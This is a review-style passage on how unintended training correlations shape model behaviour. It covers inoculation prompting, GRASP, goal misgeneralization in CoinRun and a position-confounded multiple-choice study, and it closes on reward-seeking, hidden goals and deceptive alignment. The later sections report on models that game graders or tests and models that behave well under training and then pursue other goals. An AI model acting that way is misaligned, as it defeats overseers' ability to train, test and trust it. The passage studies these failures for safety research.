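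The meaning of the instruction matters. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that didn't mention them did not. In another experiment, the team first trained a model to speak Spanish whenever its instructions said it was Bob. "You are Bob" then kept out Spanish about as well as directly asking for Spanish did. The same method worked less well with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

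Tan and colleagues think this also explains the teaching control. If a request says the insecure code is for teaching, the context already accounts for the flaws, much as an inoculation instruction would.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on an ordinary spurious correlation in their own *Inoculation Prompting*. They selected restaurant reviews for training so that those mentioning ambience always had high ratings and the others always low ones, then reversed the correlation in the test. Some training prompts told the model that reviews mentioning ambience have higher ratings. The best of these instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the biased reviews. Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

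Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction by checking how strongly it brings out the unwanted trait before fine-tuning. In four of their five tests, that strength correlated with how well the instruction later worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, and none of the candidate instructions brought out the trait.

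The method can be sensitive to wording. In one experiment, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Developers also have to identify the unwanted trait before they can ask for it. Nobody would have written an instruction against emergent misalignment before Betley's team discovered it.

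### How much of the wanted trait survives

Inoculation can also suppress the wanted trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Shifting the Gradient* by training a small Qwen model on malicious answers written entirely in capitals, treating the capitals as a harmless trait that the model should still learn. They compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering, which adds a direction for the unwanted trait to the model's representations only during training.

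| Method | "Evil" score (0–100) | Use of capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.5 | 54.8% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Both methods removed more than half of the malice and nearly half of the capitals. Stronger versions of each method kept out almost all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

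Inoculation prompting and preventative steering both supply the unwanted trait during training, but they work differently. Inoculation prompting lowers the loss on malicious answers, as the surprise explanation predicts. Preventative steering can raise the loss at strengths that still protect the model, so reduced surprise can't fully explain why it works. Steering also does more for a model that is already malicious. When Grant and colleagues gave such a model further malicious training, steering left its score 61 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning did. Inoculation with instructions drawn from a set of three made a difference of less than one point, and a single fixed instruction helped only modestly.

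### Inoculation adapters

An instruction can't bring out a trait that the model refuses to show or an ability it doesn't have. Riché and colleagues therefore put the trait into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and train while its original parameters stay fixed. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
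2. Freeze this adapter, attach a second one, and train the second on data that show both traits.
3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with the second.

While the second adapter trains, the first already supplies the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. In one test, the researchers trained the second adapter on reckless advice about extreme sports translated into French, aiming to teach the model French without making it broadly misaligned. They had trained the first adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations, unrelated to sport, that were rewritten to contain egregious misbehaviour. In general, an adapter trained on unrelated data worked about as well as one trained on closely matched data, so developers can reuse one adapter for several tasks. An adapter with random weights gave no protection.

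Another test used an ability that an instruction could not bring out: writing in a cipher that shifts every letter. The training answers were in French, encoded with this cipher. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher, although it saw no ordinary French during fine-tuning. With inoculation adapters, it learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to keep the cipher out. However, even ordinary fine-tuning taught the cipher rather poorly, so the test doesn't show whether adapters can keep out an ability the model would otherwise learn well.

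Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine such setups with models from five families. They tried three versions of the adapter method. The plain version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. In the other two, the model learned when to turn the first adapter down. One of these kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning but suppressed the unwanted trait only about as well as preventative steering. In general, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more kept less of the wanted one.

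On average, the three versions combined suppression and retention better than the older methods. The confidence intervals were wide and the results varied a lot between setups, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Riché and colleagues also warn that a trait that seems suppressed may survive and appear only under certain conditions.

### Blocking a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach and withholds the unwanted concept during training. Developers first find a direction u in the model's representations that corresponds to the concept. At every training step, they replace each representation h with

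h − (h · u) u

which removes its component along u. This is similar to erasing a concept from a finished model, but here the aim is to make the model learn the new task without using the concept. Developers need to identify the right direction first, and a direction from one dataset may be wrong for another. Li and colleagues showed this with two copies of a model called Olmo, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code. Removing the medical copy's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction they had found in the insecure-code copy raised the figure to 15.3%.

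The method also withholds anything useful that the model had stored along the direction. For example, a medical model might need a concept of deception to recognise a patient who is hiding symptoms. "Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning" therefore proposes GRASP, which leaves the existing concept in place and only prevents fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more.

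### Preventing new reliance with GRASP

GRASP fine-tunes the model twice. The first run serves only to find the unwanted direction:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest pattern in each ΔW, then discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing that pattern from every gradient before adjusting the weights.

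The second step uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one direction v in the layer's input and produces one direction u in its output. The number σ is the strength of the pattern, and the first pattern is the strongest. In the third step, GRASP replaces each gradient g with

g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ.

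A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this differs from ablation. Suppose u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 0), so the unwanted pattern involves only the top-left weight.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Change from ordinary fine-tuning | +5, +1 | +1, +2 |
| Weights after ordinary fine-tuning | 9, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Weights if GRASP removes the pattern from this change | 4, 2 | 3, 5 |
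| Original weights as they act under ablation of u₁ | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

GRASP keeps the top left weight at 4. Ablation makes the first output zero for every input, so the model has to learn the task without the 4 and the 1 from its earlier training.

One test of GRASP used a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuning task was to write insecure code, so a successful method had to preserve that behavior while preventing misaligned answers to 800 general prompts. The model wrote insecure code in 39.9% of cases before fine-tuning.

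| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, first way of finding directions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, second way | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three passes, GRASP kept 98% of the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning. If we count only the improvement over the original model, it kept 97%, compared with 83% for the first version of concept ablation. GRASP gave no misaligned answers out of 800, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. The table leaves out incoherent answers. Including them substantially changes the misalignment rate of the ordinarily fine-tuned model, to 59.1%, but GRASP's rate stays at zero.

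The team also tried a version of GRASP that found the direction from examples labelled as aligned or misaligned. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass but rose to 3.3% after two. They think the model learned to encode the persona in other directions.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a much smaller model on 7,049 conversations containing bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 22 answers to 4. On medical questions, the model matched the style of the training data as closely as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 2.28 out of 5 both times. Ablation during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned but raised the style score to 2.85. Deleting the direction after training lowered misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general prompts.

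Riché and colleagues object to experiments like these two, in which the wanted trait is narrow and the unwanted trait is a broader version of it. Any method that limits generalization will look good in such a test, even if it would also stop a useful trait from spreading to new situations.

The third experiment used the financial advice from Reddit that had shifted a model's politics. Of its 3,407 documents, 70% leaned right and the rest were neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP raised it to 0.397, less than half the increase. The financial content of the answers scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. But the original model had scored 1.69, so both kinds of fine-tuning made the advice worse, and the experiment is little evidence of whether GRASP can preserve a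 real improvement.

### What GRASP has to assume

Given the earlier result that training data alone can't show which correlations are unintended, GRASP has to rely on assumptions to find its direction without labels. It assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task has many parts that push in different directions. It also assumes that the trait's average push is much larger than the task's.

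Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the strongest pattern in ΔW is close to the unwanted one. If a is the average strength of the trait's push, m the size of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread, then

match ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − sampling error

where a match of 1 means that GRASP has found exactly the right pattern. The sampling error shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the task's push is half as large as the trait's and spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, before sampling error. If the task's push is twice as large as the trait's, the lower limit is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

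The argument for the last assumption is that an unexpected correlation produces large gradients. A pretrained model does not predict that every programming answer will come from someone hiding flaws, so training has to change it a lot to fit such answers. But a wanted trait can be just as unexpected. In the experiment with French advice about extreme sports, every answer was in French, which the model did not use by default. French might well have been the strongest pattern, and GRASP would then have removed the trait the developers wanted.

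The team chose datasets for which the assumptions were plausible. In the medical and political experiments, the strongest pattern dominated, accounting for about 60% of the variation in the weight changes, and the next was much weaker. Misalignment and political drift fell while the models still performed the tasks, which is evidence that the dominant pattern was the unwanted one. Its dominance alone would not show that. The team recommends that developers inspect the pattern and use their knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it.

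## When an unintended correlation becomes a wrong goal

When a correlation breaks, a model that relied on it usually just gets answers wrong, as the pneumonia network did when it ranked patients in Indiana badly. A program that takes many actions in a row can instead keep its skill at finding routes and avoiding obstacles but use it to reach the wrong thing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that in new conditions the program competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

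### Competence aimed at the wrong thing

Most of the research uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not told. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed this bot too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did much less harm.

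Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem for reinforcement learning. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in new conditions because it acts capably but appears to maximise a different reward. To decide whether an agent is pursuing any goal at all, they compare two explanations of its path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over possible goals R

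p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over fixed rules d for reacting to what is in view

If p_agent is larger, the path looks like the pursuit of some goal. In a test on artificial paths through a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule explanation. A lower figure means the path is more probable, so this path counts as goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised one route and wandered at random elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, so its path doesn't count as goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from behaviour.

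Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any learning system. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning a little tuning would get it to do the task. Its behaviour must also fit an unintended goal instead of the intended one, though the model doesn't need to represent that goal internally. They count the pneumonia network as a case, with "detect the hospital" as its wrong goal.

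Calling the network's reliance on the hospital a goal seems to stretch the word. The network produces one number per scan and takes no steps towards anything, so the word "goal" doesn't help us predict anything that "correlation" didn't. It is more useful when a system keeps heading for the same outcome from different starting points. For some agents, there is also evidence of a goal inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that seemed to track a piece of cheese in a maze. Editing the activity in those channels could send the agent to other squares, although moving the cheese itself worked better.

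### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

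"Reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not distinguish them. Running right was apparently easier to learn. The agent might instead have been looking for the wall that the coin had always stood beside, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

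The training method also used a critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward. It gave its highest estimates next to the wall, whether or not the coin was there, so two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

A wrong goal can also begin as a useful step towards the right one. In another game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Before opening the last chest, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

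Varying the coin's position largely solves the CoinRun problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins evenly over the last 20% of each level, and the agents then went for coins anywhere in the level. But a little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with cheese in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

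### A claimed solution

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, as its full title has it, describes a method that needs no reward information from the new levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, call the method ACE, short for algorithm for concept extrapolation. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept learned in training to situations where its old definition no longer settles what to do. ACE works as follows:

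1. Train an agent in the usual way, with the coin always at the end.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without giving it any reward.
3. Compare the new images with the old ones, and construct two reward functions that both fit the training levels but disagree on the new ones.
4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each, and ask which is right.
5. Train the agent further on the new levels, using the chosen reward function.

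| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose one | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent got most of its coins by running into them. ACE improved the result by 16.2 percentage points over simply moving right, while ordinary training improved it by 3.6. The ACE agent also turned back for coins that the ordinary agent left behind.

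"Solving" is still too strong a word, because the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels and the experiment covered only one game. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes it hard for others to check. More fundamentally, ACE needed levels in which the coin was not at the end, and the best result needed a person to say whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. Both supply information that the training levels lack. Fortune (2023) reported that the company behind ACE wanted to reduce the 50 levels to none. The system would then have to anticipate that the coin could move without ever seeing it elsewhere.

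### When the answer is always A

Language models can misgeneralize in a similar way, even from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values, in which the computer first asked the user for each value. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer. Every example had included questions, so the examples fitted the rule "ask at least one question" as well as "ask for what you don't know".

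Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced a stronger effect with reinforcement learning in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made A the correct option. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn rewards either by solving the problems or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

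Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A on 94% of questions, up from 26%. Always choosing A would give about 25% accuracy. The larger Qwen2.5 models largely didn't learn the shortcut and kept their high accuracy. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B was the second largest of the ten models.

Some models could still do the mathematics. In one problem about juice box prices, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of $2, which was option D, but then answered A. Mishra and colleagues used two methods to measure how often this happened. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from a strict check that the last number in the reasoning was correct, and the second comes from another language model's judgement of the reasoning.

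| Correct reasoning, wrong option | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with A always correct | Then retrained on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% | 17.8% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% | 0% / 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 5.4% | 0% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% | 1.2% / 11.1% |

The two measures differ a lot for Qwen2.5-3B, so the exact frequency is uncertain, but both rise sharply in three of these models. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the models had forgotten their mathematics.

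The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after the biased training, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. The researchers also asked it to choose a career, with "earning money by killing people" as option A and honest work as option B. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts, up from 4%. When they swapped the options, it never chose killing, because it had learned to prefer a position. A tester who tried only one order could easily have mistaken this for a change in the model's values, as in emergent misalignment.

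Retraining on shuffled options fixed some models, but others kept part of the habit of choosing A. Qwen2.5-3B's answers no longer contradicted its reasoning. Two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects, and the model still chose killing in 70% of attempts when it was option A. Both probes are small, but they show why good results on the original task don't establish that the habit is gone.

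"Choose A" is a goal only in a weak sense, because the model doesn't plan towards it or overcome obstacles to reach it. It meets Shah and colleagues' definition, since the model can solve the problems and its answers consistently fit a different aim, but it is more like a reflex than the behaviour of the agent that followed the wrong bot.

### How earlier training shapes later goals

When training data are consistent with several goals, it would help to predict which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 108 agents in simple mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object. After training, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested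 all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that the agents had never seen.

Nothing in training had determined how the agents should choose, so they might have chosen haphazardly. To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and the first over the third 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent with circular preferences. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the favourite in the rest. Excluding near ties, the predictions were right for about 90% of pairs. This figure also covers 190 agents from a later experiment, in which some mazes contained a distracting object during training. The agents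 therefore had fairly coherent preferences in situations they had not been trained for.

Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. Goals from early training also persisted. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.

Brown and Young explain such results with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. In a simplified version, training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a target, which we can set at 1. Each feature receives a share of the increase in proportion to the square of its salience s:

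increase for a feature = s² / (sum of s² over the object's features) × (1 − object's current value).

Suppose shapes have a salience of 2 and colours a salience of 1. A shape then gets four fifths of any increase and a colour gets one fifth.

| Training | Diamond | Cross | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

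After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.20, so it has less left to learn about crosses. The value of the diamond doesn't change, because the second stage contains no diamonds. In this example, the final agent values a red diamond at 1.16 and a red cross at 1.00, so it still prefers its old goal. The real agents showed the same pattern of strengthened shared features and weaker new ones.

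The full model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. Even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than the alternatives they tried. The order of the stages mattered less than the example might suggest, since a version of the model that ignored it did almost as well overall.

It is less clear that agents usually prefer shape to colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow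 line through either colour channel. When offered a yellow gem and a green line, some agents preferred the gem and others the line, although they differed only in random seed. The likely reason is that agents relying on the red channel could detect the gem much better than the line, while those relying on the green channel could detect both.

The apparent preference for colour therefore came largely from an arbitrary choice of channel. This explanation is incomplete, since on black backgrounds an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line. But it is also a reason to be cautious about Brown and Young's findings on shape. They used one network design and trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so the findings may not carry over to other systems.

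### Correlations that don't become goals

Most unintended correlations probably never become goals. A language model can associate "cat" with contradiction, or flowers with pleasantness, without pursuing any goal. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires two things: training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in new settings, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one during training but not afterwards. Even then, the agent may learn the intended goal.

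Whether an unintended correlation becomes a wrong goal depends on much else, as Shah and colleagues' experiment with monsters shows. Their agent gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it without a shield. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields was sensible. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. In *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, an online discussion, the team explain that this result took a lot of adjustment. At first, the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead, so the team made the monsters faster. In other versions, the agent moved around without much planning.

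This history shows that a correlation alone isn't enough to produce a particular wrong goal. Wrong goals may still be common, because an agent that runs away may have learned some other unintended goal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce failures, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. They suggest varying features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many lead to a wrong goal.

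### When the reward is wrong

Some wrong goals come from the reward itself. The program that paused Tetris and the hiring model that copied prejudiced recruiters both did what their scoring rules favoured. Langosco and colleagues distinguish such cases from goal misgeneralization by how the bad behaviour scores. It scores high when the reward is wrong and low in goal misgeneralization, as when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin and gets no reward.

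It can be hard to tell whether a model learned a wrong goal from an unintended correlation or was rewarded for the wrong behaviour. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training had included mostly innocent questions, so the goal of giving informative answers fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have rated this advice highly. In that case OpenAI would need to correct the ratings, and looking for an unintended correlation would not help.

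### Varied training as an alternative to removal

When the reward is correct, varying the training often seems better than removing the correlated feature. The CoinRun agent needs to move right, and the agent in the key game needs to collect some keys. Erasing "right" or "key" from the network could damage these abilities along with the wrong goal, as happened with word overlap. Moving the coin around during training changes the agent's goal but leaves its abilities intact. Removal makes more sense for a feature the task never requires, such as an applicant's race.

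Situations that reveal the wrong goal may be too rare to influence training much. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a simple argument for this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of at most 1 per level, and the wrong goal fails only in a fraction α of training levels. Pursuing the wrong goal then lowers its average reward by at most α. If α is 0.01, an agent can ignore the cheese and still come within 0.01 of the best possible average. Training that stops within that range may leave the wrong goal in place. If the cheese is always elsewhere once the agent is in use, the same agent may earn almost no reward.

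They propose training for the worst case instead. The regret of a policy π, meaning the agent's rule for choosing actions, in a level θ is the reward it misses there:

regret(π, θ) = best possible reward in θ − reward that π earns in θ.

The aim is to minimize the policy's largest regret over all levels. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and makes the agent train on them more often. If the agent ignores the cheese, those will be levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the adversary can find them without anyone specifying the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best possible average reward under any new mix of the same levels.

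In their experiments, ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% of the levels to be revealing to prevent misgeneralization in two games, and about 1% in a third. Their most advanced method succeeded in all three games at every proportion they tried above zero, down to one level in 100,000. However, it calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is seldom feasible outside such games. When the method instead estimated that reward in the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. With no revealing levels, the method worked only if the adversary could create some by editing other levels.

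The guarantee also assumes that developers can include the revealing situations in training and that the reward is right in them, and neither is certain outside a game. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's meetings with friends and learned to book restaurants. Its developers would have had to think of training it for a world in which people preferred video calls. Developers can't list every condition that stays fixed during training, just as they can't list every spurious feature of an image.

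Shah and colleagues therefore also consider keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. ACE does something similar with its two reward functions. A system that required all its models to agree might ask too often to be useful, but its developers wouldn't have to foresee each change.

The timing of the variation may also matter. The models that Mishra and colleagues trained on shuffled options from the start didn't acquire the strong preference for A, but some of the others still had it after 200 further steps on shuffled options. Brown and Young's agents also kept early goals through a second round of training. Both results suggest that developers should vary the conditions before a wrong goal forms, since later correction may not fully remove it.

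## Whether hidden goals arise the same way, and what tests can show

The CoinRun agent's wrong goal became obvious when someone moved the coin. A hidden goal steers a model's behaviour but does not show in ordinary tests, so testers don't know which change would reveal it. Some researchers expect training to produce hidden goals the same way it produced the CoinRun agent's, because a goal that coincides with the intended one throughout training and testing earns just as much reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way people could lose control of an AI system even if they specified its goal perfectly.

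### Aiming at the grader's approval

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the general argument about such substitute goals in 2019, and Joe Carlsmith developed it at length in 2023. It starts from the fact that training makes rewarded actions more likely, whatever the model's reason for choosing them. Developers design the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs, to reward what they want, so "do what the developer wants" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same action in nearly every training task. A model that can work out how its grader scores outputs could learn either rule. If it learns the second and chooses actions based on what it believes the grader will reward, it is called reward-seeking.

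When doing what the developer wants conflicts with satisfying the grader, training favours satisfying the grader. Suppose a coding model trains on 1,000 tasks, and the automatic tests that score its programs are wrong in 20 of them. A model that always writes what the developer wants earns the reward in 980 tasks, while a model that aims to pass the tests can earn it in all 1,000. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs right loses reward on levels where the coin is elsewhere.

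More varied training largely fixed CoinRun, but it may not fix reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that correctly predicts its grader will score well on the new tasks too. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that variety could even make reward-seeking worse, though this is a hypothesis and not a finding about real systems. Its reasoning is that a trick that suits one kind of task earns no reward on the others, whereas thinking about the grader can earn reward on all of them.

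A model might seek reward for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as preventing further training from changing its goals. The two kinds of model act alike while they are being graded. They could differ once grading stops, because the second kind no longer has any reason to seek reward. In the extreme case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a model behaves perfectly throughout training and then pursues something else.

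### Whether counting goals says anything

One version of the argument tries to show that hidden goals are likely by counting possible goals. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well in training, since good behaviour protects the goal from being changed. Developers intended only a few of the possible goals, so if training picked at random among the goals that produce good behaviour, it would almost always pick a hidden one.

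Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks hardly ever work on new examples. A network can fit its training data and fail on new data in far more ways than it can fit it and succeed. Yet networks usually do work on new examples, because training doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit the data. As with the toy blocks, inductive bias determines which of those rules a model learns.

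The objection removes a reason to think that hidden goals are probable, but it doesn't give a reason to think they are improbable. Nobody understands the inductive bias of large models well enough to say which goals it favours. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that fit training equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

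Others think that a language model's goals come from the characters it learned to imitate. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes motivations as high-level features used to simulate personas, which training can reinforce along with the model's outputs. On this view, a model that turns malicious is probably imitating a villain from its pretraining text, as in emergent misalignment, rather than developing a new goal. This changes which goals we should expect, but correlations still matter, because training would make a persona more common if it tended to accompany rewarded answers.

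Some misconduct needs neither explanation, because the grader rewarded it directly, as OpenAI's raters may have done when InstructGPT gave advice on stealing.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he is still very worried about future ones.

### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how reinforcement learning changes a trait that the reward doesn't target. Each possible answer gets a trait score s, for example 1 if its tone is confident and 0 if it is hesitant. Let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that answer. Then

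change in the average of s = covariance of ω and s.

The proof is short. The new average of s is the old average of ω · s. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1. The change is therefore the average of ω · s minus the average of ω times the average of s, which is the definition of covariance. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a trait from one generation to the next. (The full equation has a second term for cases where the score of a given answer changes during training, as it can when researchers measure the trait inside the model.)

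Suppose that a grader rewards only correctness, and that a model's correct answers happen to be confident more often than its wrong ones.

| Kind of answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 40% | 1.2 | 48% |
| Correct, hesitant | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, confident | 10% | 0.7 | 7% |
| Wrong, hesitant | 30% | 0.7 | 21% |

One step raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 55%. If training continued this way until every answer was correct, 67% of answers (40 out of every 60) would be confident. The share would then stop rising, but nothing would bring it back down.

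Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's hint, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured sycophancy by how far a wrong hint shifted the model's answers towards it. The formula's running total closely matched the measured change in sycophancy. Since the formula is true by definition, this mainly confirms that researchers can estimate its terms from a sample of answers. They also can't use it to forecast a change, because calculating ω requires the model from after the training step.

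The formula clarifies how training can affect a motive. A model's written reasoning about its grader becomes more common if it appears more often in answers that training makes more likely than in answers that training makes less likely. It becomes less common if the reverse is true, and its frequency stays the same if it appears equally often in both. This holds whatever the developers intended.

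Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying it across several reinforcement-learning set-ups, and hope that developers who know which pressure produces a misaligned trait can address the cause. For example, better tests would help if the grader were rewarding cheating directly, but might do little about a trait that merely accompanies correct answers.

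### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A reward-seeking model and one with the intended goal act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

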